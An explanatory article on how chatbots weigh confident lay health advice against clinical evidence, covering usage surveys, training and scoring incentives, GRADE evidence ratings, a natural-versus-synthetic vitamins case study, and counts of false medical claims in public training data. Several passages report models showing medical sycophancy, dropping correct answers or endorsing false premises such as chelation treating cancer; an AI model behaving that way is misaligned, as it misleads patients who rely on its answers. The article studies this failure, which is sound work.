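# Teaching language models to weigh confident lay health advice against clinical evidence

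## How a chatbot comes to give health advice, and what counts as clinical evidence

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text of their own. They power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, which answer questions on almost any subject, including health. Their training text includes medical journals and hospital leaflets, along with forum posts in which people describe what cured them. Lay health advice means health claims by people without clinical training, usually based on personal experience or on what others say. Clinical evidence means the findings of trials, cohort studies and systematic reviews, graded by how well they rule out other explanations. The two often agree. When they conflict, the lay claim may well be more confident and more often repeated, and the chatbot still has to settle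 on an answer.

### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

About a third of American adults now use chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) puts the figure at 34%, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found nearly the same total, 32% over the past year. The figure is lower over a shorter period. West Health (2026), working with Gallup, found in late 2025 that one in four adults had asked an AI tool about health within the past 30 days. A later KFF (2026) poll, published in June, found that 29% used AI for health information at least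 monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

Most of these people still consult doctors. In the KFF survey of early 2026, 80% of adults had asked a health professional for information or advice in the past year, and 68% had used a search engine. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the results, so the survey probably undercounts people who get health information from AI. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Young adults were the most likely to ask AI about their physical health and not follow up; 21% of all those aged 18 to 29 had done this.

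*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. Unlike surveys, these logs do not depend on what people remember and admit to. About 40% of the conversations sought general information, and nearly one in five concerned the user's own or a relative's symptoms, test results or conditions. One in seven of these personal questions was about someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. Personal questions rose in the evening and at night, when surgeries are shut. The researchers, all at Microsoft, published the study in *Nature Health* in April 2026. They classified machine-written summaries of the conversations and could not see what users did afterwards.

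In May 2024, Yun and Bickmore surveyed 297 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025). Only 63 had used a chatbot for health in the previous year.

| Source of health information | Users | Checked it elsewhere | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
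| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

Yun and Bickmore read the bottom row as a sign of caution. The last column fits that reading, but checking less is not a sign of caution. The counts are also small (12 people checked and 30 followed the advice), so the true rate of following could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 61%. The more reliable finding may be that respondents hardly distinguished between sources. The median trustworthiness rating was 4 out of 5 for every source, including forums and medical websites.

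Satisfaction is high in the newer surveys too. In June 2026, 47% of the chatbot health users surveyed by Kikuchi and colleagues called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because a user who could reliably tell a correct answer from a wrong one would often not have needed to ask.

### Four ways into an answer

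A health claim can enter a chatbot's answer through pretraining, later tuning, documents the system fetches, or the user's own message.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of how models come to produce falsehoods, describes it as learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. For each token, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

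Suppose a hundred passages in the training text begin with "putting butter on a burn", and seventy continue with "helps" and thirty with "makes it worse". If the model gives "helps" a probability of *q* and "makes it worse" a probability of 1 − *q*, its average penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*). The penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when *q* = 0.7. A model that instead gave "makes it worse" a probability of 0.7, closer to what first-aid manuals say, would have an average penalty of 0.95. Training therefore rewards the model for matching what people write, even when they are wrong.

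Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large text collections contain many factual errors, which a freshly pretrained model may reproduce. They also proved that a model trained on text without errors would still make some. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model whose probabilities match its training text should get at least about as large a share wrong as the share that appears only once in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. The same may be true of some medical facts, such as an interaction between two rarely prescribed drugs.

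How often a claim appears in the training data is not the only thing that affects whether a model favours it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes an experiment with small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that matched frequencies would favour the correct version half the time. A model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 59% when the errors were random, while models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance. The title suggests that this is because correct solutions share a rule, which takes less capacity to store than many unrelated mistakes. The paper also identifies internally consistent errors as a case where this filtering might fail. Mathematics is very different from medicine, but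 that warning is a concern for online health advice because folk theories of illness are often very consistent. For example, the rule "toxins build up and sweating flushes them out" generates hundreds of matching claims.

A person reading the same text would look at who wrote it, but a model's training data usually omits the source. Developers commonly extract the words from a web page and leave out its address, so a systematic review and an anonymous post both become unlabelled text. The writing style still offers clues, because journal abstracts and angry posts about doctors each have a recognisable style. But style is easy to copy, and supplement sellers often imitate journal abstracts.

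After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as health questions with answers that clinicians wrote. In the next step, preference tuning, human raters compare pairs of answers, a separate program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. These steps remove some errors; Kalai and colleagues cite reductions in common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But raters reward what looks good to them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that reward models can be imperfect proxies for truthfulness, and that training against them may encourage responses that merely sound plausible.

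The way language models are scored also encourages them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model with a 30% chance of being right gains by guessing. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom are OpenAI researchers, found that nine of ten prominent tests gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right loses six on average.

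Retrieval leaves the model itself unchanged. The system searches the web or a document library for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them. Depending on the quality of the search, those passages may come from a current guideline or a clinic's sales page. The model also doesn't always use what it receives. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites research from 2023 in which models judged whether a statement followed from a given text partly by whether the statement had appeared in their pretraining data.

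A chatbot's answer also depends on the user, because the model predicts it from text that includes everything typed into the conversation, such as "my sister's naturopath says it's definitely candida". Patients bring many such claims with them. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) covers a survey by the Physicians Foundation, a US non-profit, in which 31% of doctors thought that falsehoods influenced their patients a great deal, up from 24% a year earlier. In the same survey, 48% named social media as the biggest driver of misinformation and 3% named AI chatbots. These are doctors' impressions, and a doctor may not learn that a claim from social media passed through a chatbot before the appointment. Researchers use the term medical sycophancy for cases where a model drops a correct answer to agree with such a claim.

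### What counts as clinical evidence

Suppose a woman posts that a herbal tea cured her back pain in two weeks. Her post shows that she drank the tea and then felt better, but it rules out almost no other explanation for her recovery. Back pain often eases by itself within weeks. People try remedies when the pain is at its worst, which is also when it is most likely to improve. Expecting relief can bring some relief. And people the tea didn't help seldom write about it.

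A case series is a clinician's record of several patients who had the same treatment. If a doctor confirms the diagnosis and measures the pain in thirty patients who drank a tea for it, a single misremembered case can no longer explain the result. But because every patient drank the tea, the doctor can't tell whether they would have improved without it.

A cohort study supplies the comparison by following people who drink the tea and people who do not. Some pain heals on its own in both groups, so natural recovery alone cannot explain a difference between them. Confounding still can, because tea drinkers may exercise more or may have had milder pain to begin with. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measured but can do little about any they missed.

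A randomised trial assigns people by chance to drink either the tea or a dummy tea that tastes the same. With enough participants, the groups tend to match on exercise, income and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, and the dummy tea controls for the effect of expectation. A single trial can still be small or short, or give a misleading result by chance. A systematic review reduces some of these problems. Its reviewers state in advance which studies qualify, search for all of them, judge their quality and often pool the results, which guards against picking the one favourable trial. They cannot fix flawed trials or include unpublished ones.

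A randomized trial can reverse what cohort studies found. For years, cohort studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a US trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo, reported about 29% more coronary heart disease in the hormone group. Part of the usual explanation is that women who chose hormones were already healthier and better off.

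Study type alone is a crude guide, so guideline panels rate the whole body of evidence on a question, most often with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies such as cohorts traditionally starts at low. Panels then move it down, by one level for a serious problem or two for a very serious one, on five grounds:

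- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree with one another
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- too few participants to give a precise estimate
- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished

Observational evidence can also move up one level if the treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels if it changes the risk fivefold. The rating also rises if the effect grows with the dose, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. Evidence that smoking causes lung cancer can therefore reach a high rating without anyone assigning people to smoke. Evidence from a handful of small, badly run trials can drop to very low. Each rating applies to a single outcome, so the same drug may have high-certainty evidence for pain relief and low-certainty evidence on rare harms.

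### Confidence, authority and support

How sure a claim sounds, who makes it and what supports it are separate matters, but people mix them up in everyday speech. Tone is the least reliable guide of the three. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, advises its authors to match their wording to the GRADE rating of the evidence, so a treatment with moderate-certainty evidence "probably" helps and one with low-certainty evidence "may" help. Someone posting on a forum follows no such rule and can simply write that a tea works. Careful writing about evidence therefore often sounds less sure than careless writing with little evidence behind it, and a model that treated confidence as a sign of truth would tend to favor the less supported claim.

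Clinicians know more medicine than most people, so their advice is more likely to be right, but their authority is still only a stand-in for evidence. A surgeon who recommends a tea because it helped her own back is giving a testimonial, while a retired bus driver who correctly cites a good systematic review is passing on clinical evidence. Some doctors also question the authority of institutions. In the Physicians Foundation survey that TechTarget covered, 28% of doctors said that US government health agencies very often spread medical misinformation.

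All three tend to be mixed together in ordinary text, so it is hard to tell from a single answer which of them influenced the model. To find out, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others constant, for instance by giving a model the same claim with the same support, attributed once to "a doctor" and once to "a user on a forum".

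## Natural against synthetic vitamins: a forum belief checked against the trials

Many people say, often with complete confidence, that natural vitamins nourish the body while synthetic ones do nothing or do damage, and many websites repeat the claim. The evidence contradicts it for vitamin C and partly supports it for vitamin E. For folate, the evidence favors the synthetic form, which people absorb better. A chatbot that always agreed or always disagreed with believers would therefore get some of these answers wrong.

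### What believers say, and why

Kim's *Synthetic vs. Natural Vitamins*, an article on a health website, makes the usual case that vitamins in food come with enzymes and other helpers they need to work, while most tablets contain only an isolated part. Kim writes that "Ascorbic acid is NOT vitamin C" but the shell of a larger "vitamin C complex", like the peel of an orange. According to the article, people who swallow only the shell have to draw the missing parts from their own tissues, and they excrete whatever they can't use in their urine. One commenter, whose friends and family had ignored this message, planned to print many copies of the article to persuade them.

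In a cycling forum thread called *Supplements*, a rider passed on a nutritionist's advice that the body absorbs natural vitamins more easily because they are "a known entity". One reply suggested this was probably quackery. Another defended natural vitamins, saying that the body excretes most of a 1,000 mg vitamin C tablet.

The belief that natural vitamins are better than synthetic ones dates back to at least 1952, when Vitamin Products Company's pamphlet *Natural Versus Synthetic or Crystalline Vitamins* (1952) warned that purifying a food throws away its unknown factors. Lee (1954), the company's founder, argued more fully in *Synthetic Versus Natural Vitamins* that vitamins are complexes and that chemists had repeatedly mistaken one part for the whole. Many molecules also come in left-handed and right-handed versions, and Lee pointed out that living things usually make one while factories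 often make a mixture. He dismissed the experts who saw no difference, saying that commercial interests could always find an expert to say what they needed.

Some of this was reasonable, since an orange contains many things that a tablet lacks and the handedness of molecules matters in biology. An early clinical report also gave the argument some support. It described several scurvy patients whose blood levels of vitamin C rose with lemon juice but not with the synthetic vitamin. But the people making the argument often had something to sell. Lee's company made vitamins from food, and Kim's page recommends a cherry powder.

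### Vitamin C

Chemists isolated vitamin C in the early 1930s and named it ascorbic acid because it cured scurvy. Ascorbic acid is the vitamin itself, not the shell of a larger complex. *Vitamin C* (2021), a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health, gives L-ascorbic acid as another name for the vitamin. The L marks one of two mirror-image versions of the molecule. Fruit and manufactured vitamin C both contain the L version, so Lee's point about handedness does not apply here.

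Something else in fruit could still help the body absorb the vitamin. The main candidates are flavonoids, plant compounds that researchers in the 1930s called "vitamin P". Kim's list of the parts of the complex includes both bioflavonoids and rutin, which is a bioflavonoid. *Synthetic or Food-Derived Vitamin C* (Carr and Vissers, 2013) reviews the studies. In most animal experiments, fruit or flavonoids raised vitamin C levels in at least some organs. Seven human studies compared tablets or solutions with foods such as oranges, papaya, cabbage and raspberries, measuring the vitamin in blood or urine after repeated daily doses. None found an advantage for food. In one, raw broccoli did 20% worse than cooked broccoli, perhaps because people don't chew it thoroughly.

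These studies were small, with between 4 and 68 participants, so they could have missed a modest difference. The most thorough was *A Randomized Steady-State Bioavailability Study of Synthetic versus Natural (Kiwifruit-Derived) Vitamin C* (Carr, Bozonet and colleagues, 2013), in which 36 young men were randomly assigned to take either half a gold kiwifruit or a tablet every day for six weeks. Each supplied 50 mg of vitamin C, a dose at which blood levels respond steeply to small changes in intake, so a real difference should have been easy to see. The researchers measured the vitamin in plasma, urine, semen, two types of white blood cell and thigh muscle, and found no difference in any of them. The same laboratory had earlier found that kiwifruit raised vitamin C levels in mice more than the pure vitamin did, so they had some reason to expect the fruit to do better.

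One study did favour the natural side. Twelve people took 500 mg of vitamin C with or without a citrus extract, and the extract increased the amount reaching the blood by 35%. The study was small and tested only one high dose, and several other single-dose studies found no difference. Critics of ascorbic acid still quote the 35% figure as if it applied to all vitamin C in food.

The cyclist who said that the body excretes most of a 1,000 mg tablet was partly right. *Vitamin C fortification*, a 2023 review, reports that absorption falls by more than half at doses above 1,000 mg and attributes the fall to the size of the dose. Nobody gets 1,000 mg of vitamin C from ordinary fruit in one sitting, so people notice the waste only with tablets and blame it on the tablets being synthetic.

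An orange may still be better for health than a tablet, even if the body absorbs vitamin C equally well from both. In one experiment that Carr and Vissers describe, white blood cells from people who had drunk orange juice resisted DNA damage in the laboratory, while cells from people given the same amount of synthetic vitamin C did not. It is unclear whether that matters in a living person. Carr and Vissers still prefer food, because fruit also supplies fibre, minerals and other nutrients. This is a good argument for eating oranges, but it does not justify paying extra for a "natural" vitamin C tablet.

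### Vitamin E

Natural vitamin E is more potent per milligram than synthetic vitamin E because of the handedness that Lee wrote about. Alpha-tocopherol, the form that counts towards human requirements, has three carbon atoms at which the molecule can take either of two arrangements, so it has eight possible versions. Plants make only one of them, while chemical synthesis produces all eight in roughly equal amounts.

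The gut absorbs all eight versions of alpha-tocopherol. A protein in the liver then sends alpha-tocopherol into the blood, but it binds well only to the four versions with the right arrangement at one particular carbon. The body breaks down most of the rest. The US National Academies, which set recommended intakes, do not count the other four towards the requirement because the body does not store them.

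For alpha-tocopherol, a form of vitamin E, 100 mg of the synthetic version counts as 50 mg of the natural one. Many labels still use international units (IU), which already allow for part of this difference. One IU supplies 0.67 mg of usable vitamin if it is natural and 0.45 mg if it is synthetic, so a 400 IU capsule supplies 268 mg or 180 mg. Adults need about 15 mg a day, so both capsules contain at least twelve times the requirement. On the ingredient list, "d-alpha-tocopherol" is natural and "dl-alpha-tocopherol" is synthetic.

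People who say natural vitamin E is better are right that it is more potent than the synthetic form, but a larger synthetic dose makes up the difference, and higher potency is useful only if people benefit from the extra vitamin. In the Women's Health Study, a US trial, nearly 40,000 women took either natural-source vitamin E or a placebo for about ten years. The vitamin did not reduce cancer or the combined rate of major heart attacks and strokes.

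### Folate, folic acid and the MTHFR gene

Folate is the general name for vitamin B9, and folic acid is the synthetic form in fortified flour and most supplements. According to the NIH Office of Dietary Supplements' *Folate*, people absorb at least 85% of folic acid taken with food, but only about 50% of the folate naturally in food. Most food folate carries a chain of extra glutamate units, which the gut has to remove before it can absorb the vitamin. Folic acid has only one glutamate unit, so it skips this step. Because 85 divided by 50 is 1.7, nutritionists count each microgram of folic acid as 1.7 micrograms of food folate. By that measure, a 400-microgram tablet provides as much folate as about two and a half cups of boiled spinach.

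The strongest evidence for folic acid concerns neural tube defects such as spina bifida, in which the tube that becomes a baby's brain and spinal cord fails to close. In 1991 the UK Medical Research Council published a randomised trial in women who had already had an affected pregnancy. The women received 4 mg of folic acid a day, other vitamins, both, or neither. Among 1,195 completed pregnancies there were 27 neural tube defects, 6 in the groups taking folic acid and 21 in the others. The risk was 72% lower with folic acid, and the other vitamins showed no clear protection.

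A Hungarian trial published in 1992 enrolled women without that history. No neural tube defects occurred among 2,104 women given a multivitamin with 0.8 mg of folic acid, and six occurred among 2,052 given trace elements. A large study in China later examined 0.4 mg of folic acid alone. In the northern region, where the defects were common, the rate was 1.0 per 1,000 pregnancies among women who took it around conception and 4.8 among women who took none. The Chinese study did not assign women at random, so its comparison is weaker, but it supports the lower dose that health agencies now recommend.

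Much of the online case against folic acid concerns a gene called MTHFR. It carries the instructions for an enzyme that produces 5-MTHF, the main form of folate in the blood. Over half of Americans have a variant of the gene, and in some of them the enzyme works less well. Undark's *Online Misinformation Fuels a Fight Over Folic Acid* (2021) describes websites warning people with a variant that folic acid is poison to them. Many of the same sites sell genetic tests, coaching or 5-MTHF supplements, which cost more than folic acid. Taking 5-MTHF to bypass a slow enzyme sounds sensible, but it makes very little difference. The nutrition researcher Barry Shane told Undark that folate goes through a cycle hundreds or thousands of times a day, so folate that skips the enzyme once soon comes back to it.

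The variant's effect on blood folate is also modest. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates in *MTHFR Gene Variant and Folic Acid Facts* that people with two copies of the most studied variant have about 16% less folate in their blood than people with none, when both groups take the same amount of folic acid. It recommends 400 micrograms of folic acid a day for anyone who could become pregnant, with or without a variant. The Food Fortification Initiative goes further in *MTHFR & Folic Acid Fortification* (2026), calling the claim that people with a variant must buy 5-MTHF to prevent birth defects "financially predatory". The organisation promotes fortified food, so it is not neutral, but its advice on pregnancy matches the CDC's.

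Official sources differ a little on 5-MTHF. The NIH Office of Dietary Supplements accepts that some people with the variant might benefit from it but calls the research inconclusive. The body absorbs 5-MTHF at least as well as folic acid. Nobody has run a suitable trial of whether it prevents neural tube defects, but Shane thinks a well-made product may be adequate.

Experts told Undark that a trial of 5-MTHF would be unethical because some women would have to go without folic acid. A reader objected that the comparison group could take folic acid. That is fair, but women given only 5-MTHF would still go without a proven protection. Neural tube defects affect about 6 in 10,000 US births, so the trial would also need roughly 130,000 pregnancies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% higher risk.

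Believers also have personal evidence. In a comment under the Undark article, a parent described an eight-year-old whose dangerous outbursts stopped after the family removed folic acid from her diet. The parent ruled out a placebo effect because the girl had not known about the change. That is a better argument than most testimonials offer, but the parent knew about the change and was also judging the girl's behaviour, which might have improved anyway.

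Folic acid doses of 300 or 400 micrograms leave some unprocessed folic acid in the blood, and the NIH Office of Dietary Supplements says the possible effects are not well understood. Large amounts can also hide the anaemia that signals a lack of vitamin B12. US authorities therefore set an upper limit for adults of 1,000 micrograms a day, not counting natural folate in food. A person can doubt the safety of very high doses and still accept the 400 micrograms that protect a pregnancy.

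### The trials in which supplements did harm

Those who believe natural vitamins are better than synthetic ones can cite large randomised trials in which synthetic vitamins made participants worse off. The results surprised the researchers, who had expected the vitamins to prevent cancer.

| Trial | Participants | Daily dose | Result against comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBC (Finland, 1994) | 29,133 male smokers | 20 mg beta-carotene | 18% more lung cancer, 8% more deaths |
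| CARET (US, 1996) | 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers | 30 mg beta-carotene plus 25,000 IU vitamin A | 28% more lung cancer, 17% more deaths |
| SELECT (North America, 2011 follow-up) | About 35,000 men | 400 IU synthetic vitamin E | 17% more prostate cancer |

In all three trials, the comparison group took a placebo or went without the vitamin in question, and no group took the same dose of the natural form. The trials can therefore show that these supplements harmed these people, but not that being synthetic was the reason. The doses were also far above what people get from food, and most participants in the beta-carotene trials smoked or had smoked.

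Other results make the synthetic explanation less likely. The Physicians' Health Study gave synthetic beta-carotene to about 11,000 US doctors, few of them smokers, for around twelve years and found neither harm nor benefit. Men in ATBC who took 50 mg of synthetic vitamin E a day had about a third fewer prostate cancers, the opposite of the SELECT result. In SELECT, men who took the vitamin E with selenium had no clear increase in prostate cancer.

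Natural vitamin E also did badly in the HOPE trial and its extension, which gave 400 IU a day to patients with vascular disease or diabetes. After about seven years, heart failure was 13% more common with vitamin E than with placebo. The trial was not designed to test this outcome, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the safest reading of these trials is that high-dose supplements can be harmful whether natural or synthetic, and that smokers in particular should avoid high-dose beta-carotene.

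### What twenty testimonials are worth

Someone who has read twenty posts praising natural vitamin C may feel that so many people can't all be wrong. A calculation with invented numbers shows when that feeling is justified. Suppose a reader gives the claim "natural vitamin C works better than tablets" odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Each testimonial multiplies the odds by 1.2. A null trial, one that finds no difference, multiplies them by 0.1.

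| What the reader has seen | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| Twenty independent posts | 0.25 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 9.6 | 91% |
| Twenty posts copying one source | 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30 | 23% |
| The copied posts and a null trial | 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 3% |
| The independent posts and a null trial | 9.6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.96 | 49% |

The starting odds are a judgement made before reading any of the posts, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. The factor of 1.2 assumes that a post like this is 20% more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. That may be too high, because people seldom write about remedies that failed. If the posts would appear just as often either way, the factor is 1, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 20% even after a thousand posts.

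Multiplying by 1.2 twenty times also assumes that the posts are independent, so that an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Copied posts violate that assumption. The 2012 blog post *dont be fooled with vitamin c suppliments* contains the same passage as Kim's article, including the misspelling "acorbic acid", without credit. A page from the supplement company Smidge, *Why real food vitamin C is better than ascorbic acid*, lists nearly the same ingredients in the supposed complex. A reader who counts all three as separate evidence is probably counting one claim three times, and a language model with repetition bias could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

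The factor of one tenth assumes a trial with about a 90% chance of detecting the difference if there is one. A small trial with only a 50% chance would roughly halve the odds, leaving the reader of the copied posts at about 14%. The trial must also test the claim being made. The kiwifruit trial is strong evidence about absorption but weak evidence about whether people who eat fruit get fewer colds.

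The same arithmetic applies to genetic tests. Undark interviewed a mother who suspected that the MTHFR gene was causing her son's mood swings, and DNA tests then found variants in everyone in the family. Even if the test is always positive when the gene is the cause, more than half of people test positive anyway, so a positive result less than doubles the odds that she was right.

### Answering a confident believer

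Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I have the MTHFR gene and I know synthetic vitamins are useless, so which natural brand should I buy?" The question contains a false premise, and a list of brands would not correct it. A good answer would first ask whether the person could become pregnant, because a mistake could do the most damage in early pregnancy. The neural tube closes within 28 days of conception, often before a woman knows she is pregnant, so going without folic acid for even a few weeks can matter.

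The answer should also be clear about what the believer has right. Whole foods supply more than vitamin tablets do, natural vitamin E is more potent than the synthetic form, much of a very large dose of vitamin C goes to waste, and some high-dose supplements have harmed people. The answer should be equally clear that ascorbic acid is vitamin C and that people with common MTHFR variants can use folic acid. It should also include the caveat that nobody knows whether 5-MTHF prevents neural tube defects as well as folic acid does.

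Someone who wants vitamin C can buy the cheap tablets. Someone who needs vitamin E should compare the milligrams of alpha-tocopherol, and a woman who could become pregnant should choose a supplement with 400 micrograms of folic acid. A more expensive supplement labeled "whole food" may not be natural. An article by an opponent of synthetic vitamins, *serious dangers of synthetic unnatural vitamins*, warns that manufacturers have to "spike" such products with synthetic vitamins to reach the amounts on the label. In *Do vitamins in pills differ from those in food?* (Rosenbloom), a nutrition professor estimates that a pill with only natural ingredients would be the size of a golf ball.

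No published study appears to have tested 2026 chatbots on the natural-versus-synthetic question, so how often they give an answer like this is unknown. A useful test would ask about vitamin C, vitamin E and folate separately, since the correct answer differs for each. It would also ask each question twice, once neutrally and once in the words of a convinced believer. A model that followed the evidence would give the same facts both times and would agree with the believer that natural vitamin E is more potent.

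## Unsupported medical claims found in public training data

Some developers, unlike companies such as OpenAI and Google, publish the text their chatbots learned from, so outsiders can count how often a false health claim appears in it and check whether the model repeats the claim. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) did this in *Diagnosing our datasets* for 12 disputed or debunked claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They searched Dolma, C4 and RedPajama, three public collections made up mostly of web pages. Dolma, the largest, contains about 2.3 trillion tokens.

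### Counting the documents behind a claim

Nobody can read that much text, so Jia and colleagues worked from samples. They reduced each claim to a pair of keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and went through four steps. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

1. They counted the documents that contain both keywords anywhere. Suppose there are 200,000.
2. Two words can share a page without having anything to do with each other. The researchers therefore looked for documents with the keywords within 200 characters of each other, roughly two or three sentences, and kept at most 100. If they had to scan 250 documents to find 100, close matches make up 40%.
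3. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each close match as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. Suppose it labels 30 as supporting, 50 as opposing and 20 as unclear.
4. The supporting share leaves out the unclear documents, so it is 30 ÷ (30 + 50), or 37.5%. The estimated number of supporting documents is 30% of 40% of 200,000, or 24,000.

With a sample of only 100 documents, a measured share of 31% could reflect a true share anywhere from about 23% to 41%, even if every document took a side. The researchers checked GPT-4o's grading against two people on another task, which involved medical abbreviations, but they report no such check for the disputed claims. The totals also include many copies of the same text.

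Keyword searches miss claims phrased in other words. A parent who writes "he stopped talking after his jabs" is making the claim about vaccines and autism without using either keyword, so these searches may undercount lay advice in particular.

| Claim | Supporting share, Dolma | Supporting documents, Dolma | Supporting share, C4 | Supporting share, RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 66% | 330 | 95% | 54% |
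| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson therapy (a juice diet with coffee enemas) treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 44% | 25% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 | – | 35% |
| Masks lower oxygen levels | 29% | 390 | 0% | 33% |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 990 | 44% | 24% |
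| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 19% | 0% |
| 5G causes COVID-19 | 13% | 7,000 | – | 4% |
| MMS (a bleach solution) treats autism | 6% | 120 | 58% | 5% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 4% | 10% |

In Dolma, opposing documents outnumber supporting ones for nine of the twelve claims. Some of the high C4 figures come from very little text. The 95% for magnet therapy corresponds to about 45 supporting documents in the whole collection, and the 58% for MMS to about eight. C4 also predates the pandemic, so it has nothing on COVID-19.

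A claim can have a high supporting share because few people refute it. Only about 330 documents in Dolma recommend magnets for arthritis, but even fewer argue against them. The claim that vaccines cause autism has 46,000 supporting documents and an estimated 100,000 opposing ones. Some documents also oppose well-supported medicine. Of the Dolma documents that took a side on whether the MMR vaccine is safe and prevents measles, 17% disagreed, drawing on personal anecdotes.

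GPT-4o also sorted the Dolma documents by type of website. The documents supporting the disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few came from peer-reviewed research, medical encyclopedias or forums for clinicians. Patient forums were not among the main sources either, which weakens the case for removing them from training data.

### The same claim, asked in two ways

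Jia and colleagues then tested the claims on four general models, Alpaca, Flan T5, OLMo Instruct and LLaMA 3.1 Instruct. They asked about each claim directly ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and in a form that presupposed it ("How does X cause Y?"). Denials made up 85% of answers to the direct questions, and support made up 10%. When the question presupposed the claim, denials fell to 54% and support rose to 31%.

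One example is chelation, a treatment with metal-binding drugs that doctors prescribe for lead poisoning. When asked whether there was evidence that chelation treats cancer, all four models correctly answered that there was no reliable evidence. When asked how it treats cancer, Flan T5 answered only that chelation is used for cancer. The answers from Alpaca and LLaMA 3.1 suggested that it might work and mentioned the lack of evidence only later.

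Four models and 12 claims give only 48 answers to each form of question, so support rose from about 5 answers to about 15. One author sorted all the answers by hand. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though a difference of ten answers is probably more than chance.

Extra medical training did not solve the problem. Jia and colleagues also tested models that other teams had trained further on medical papers, guidelines or clinical notes. These models supported 17% of the claims when asked about them directly and 27% when the question presupposed that the claims were true.

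All of these models are now old, and the four general ones were small even for their time, with 7 to 11 billion parameters. But larger models had the same weakness. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tested then-leading models on patient questions about cancer containing a false assumption, and none corrected more than 30% of the assumptions. The models did especially badly when a patient wrongly assumed that no treatment was available or that a side effect was inevitable. The best performer was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

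*Apertus* (2025) reports better results for a newer open model of the same name. The model resisted confirming harmful medical beliefs and did much better at this than other models whose parameters are public. However, it did worse in languages with less training text, and the paper says the risk needs more systematic testing.

The training data alone cannot explain the gap between the two question forms, because each model had learned from the same text whichever way the researchers asked. One possible explanation is that different people write the pages resembling each question. Sceptics write pages asking whether chelation treats cancer, while pages explaining how it supposedly works come mostly from people who believe in it or sell it. A model that continues each question as the web usually does would then deny the claim when asked whether chelation treats cancer and explain it when asked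 how. Jia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### From the training data to the answer

A claim's presence in the training data does not establish that the model will support it. Jia and colleagues tested for a relationship between the two by scoring each answer 0 for denial, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support, then adding the scores for both question forms. The totals had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the share of supporting documents for a claim and −0.20 with their number. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated. With so few claims, chance could easily produce either figure.

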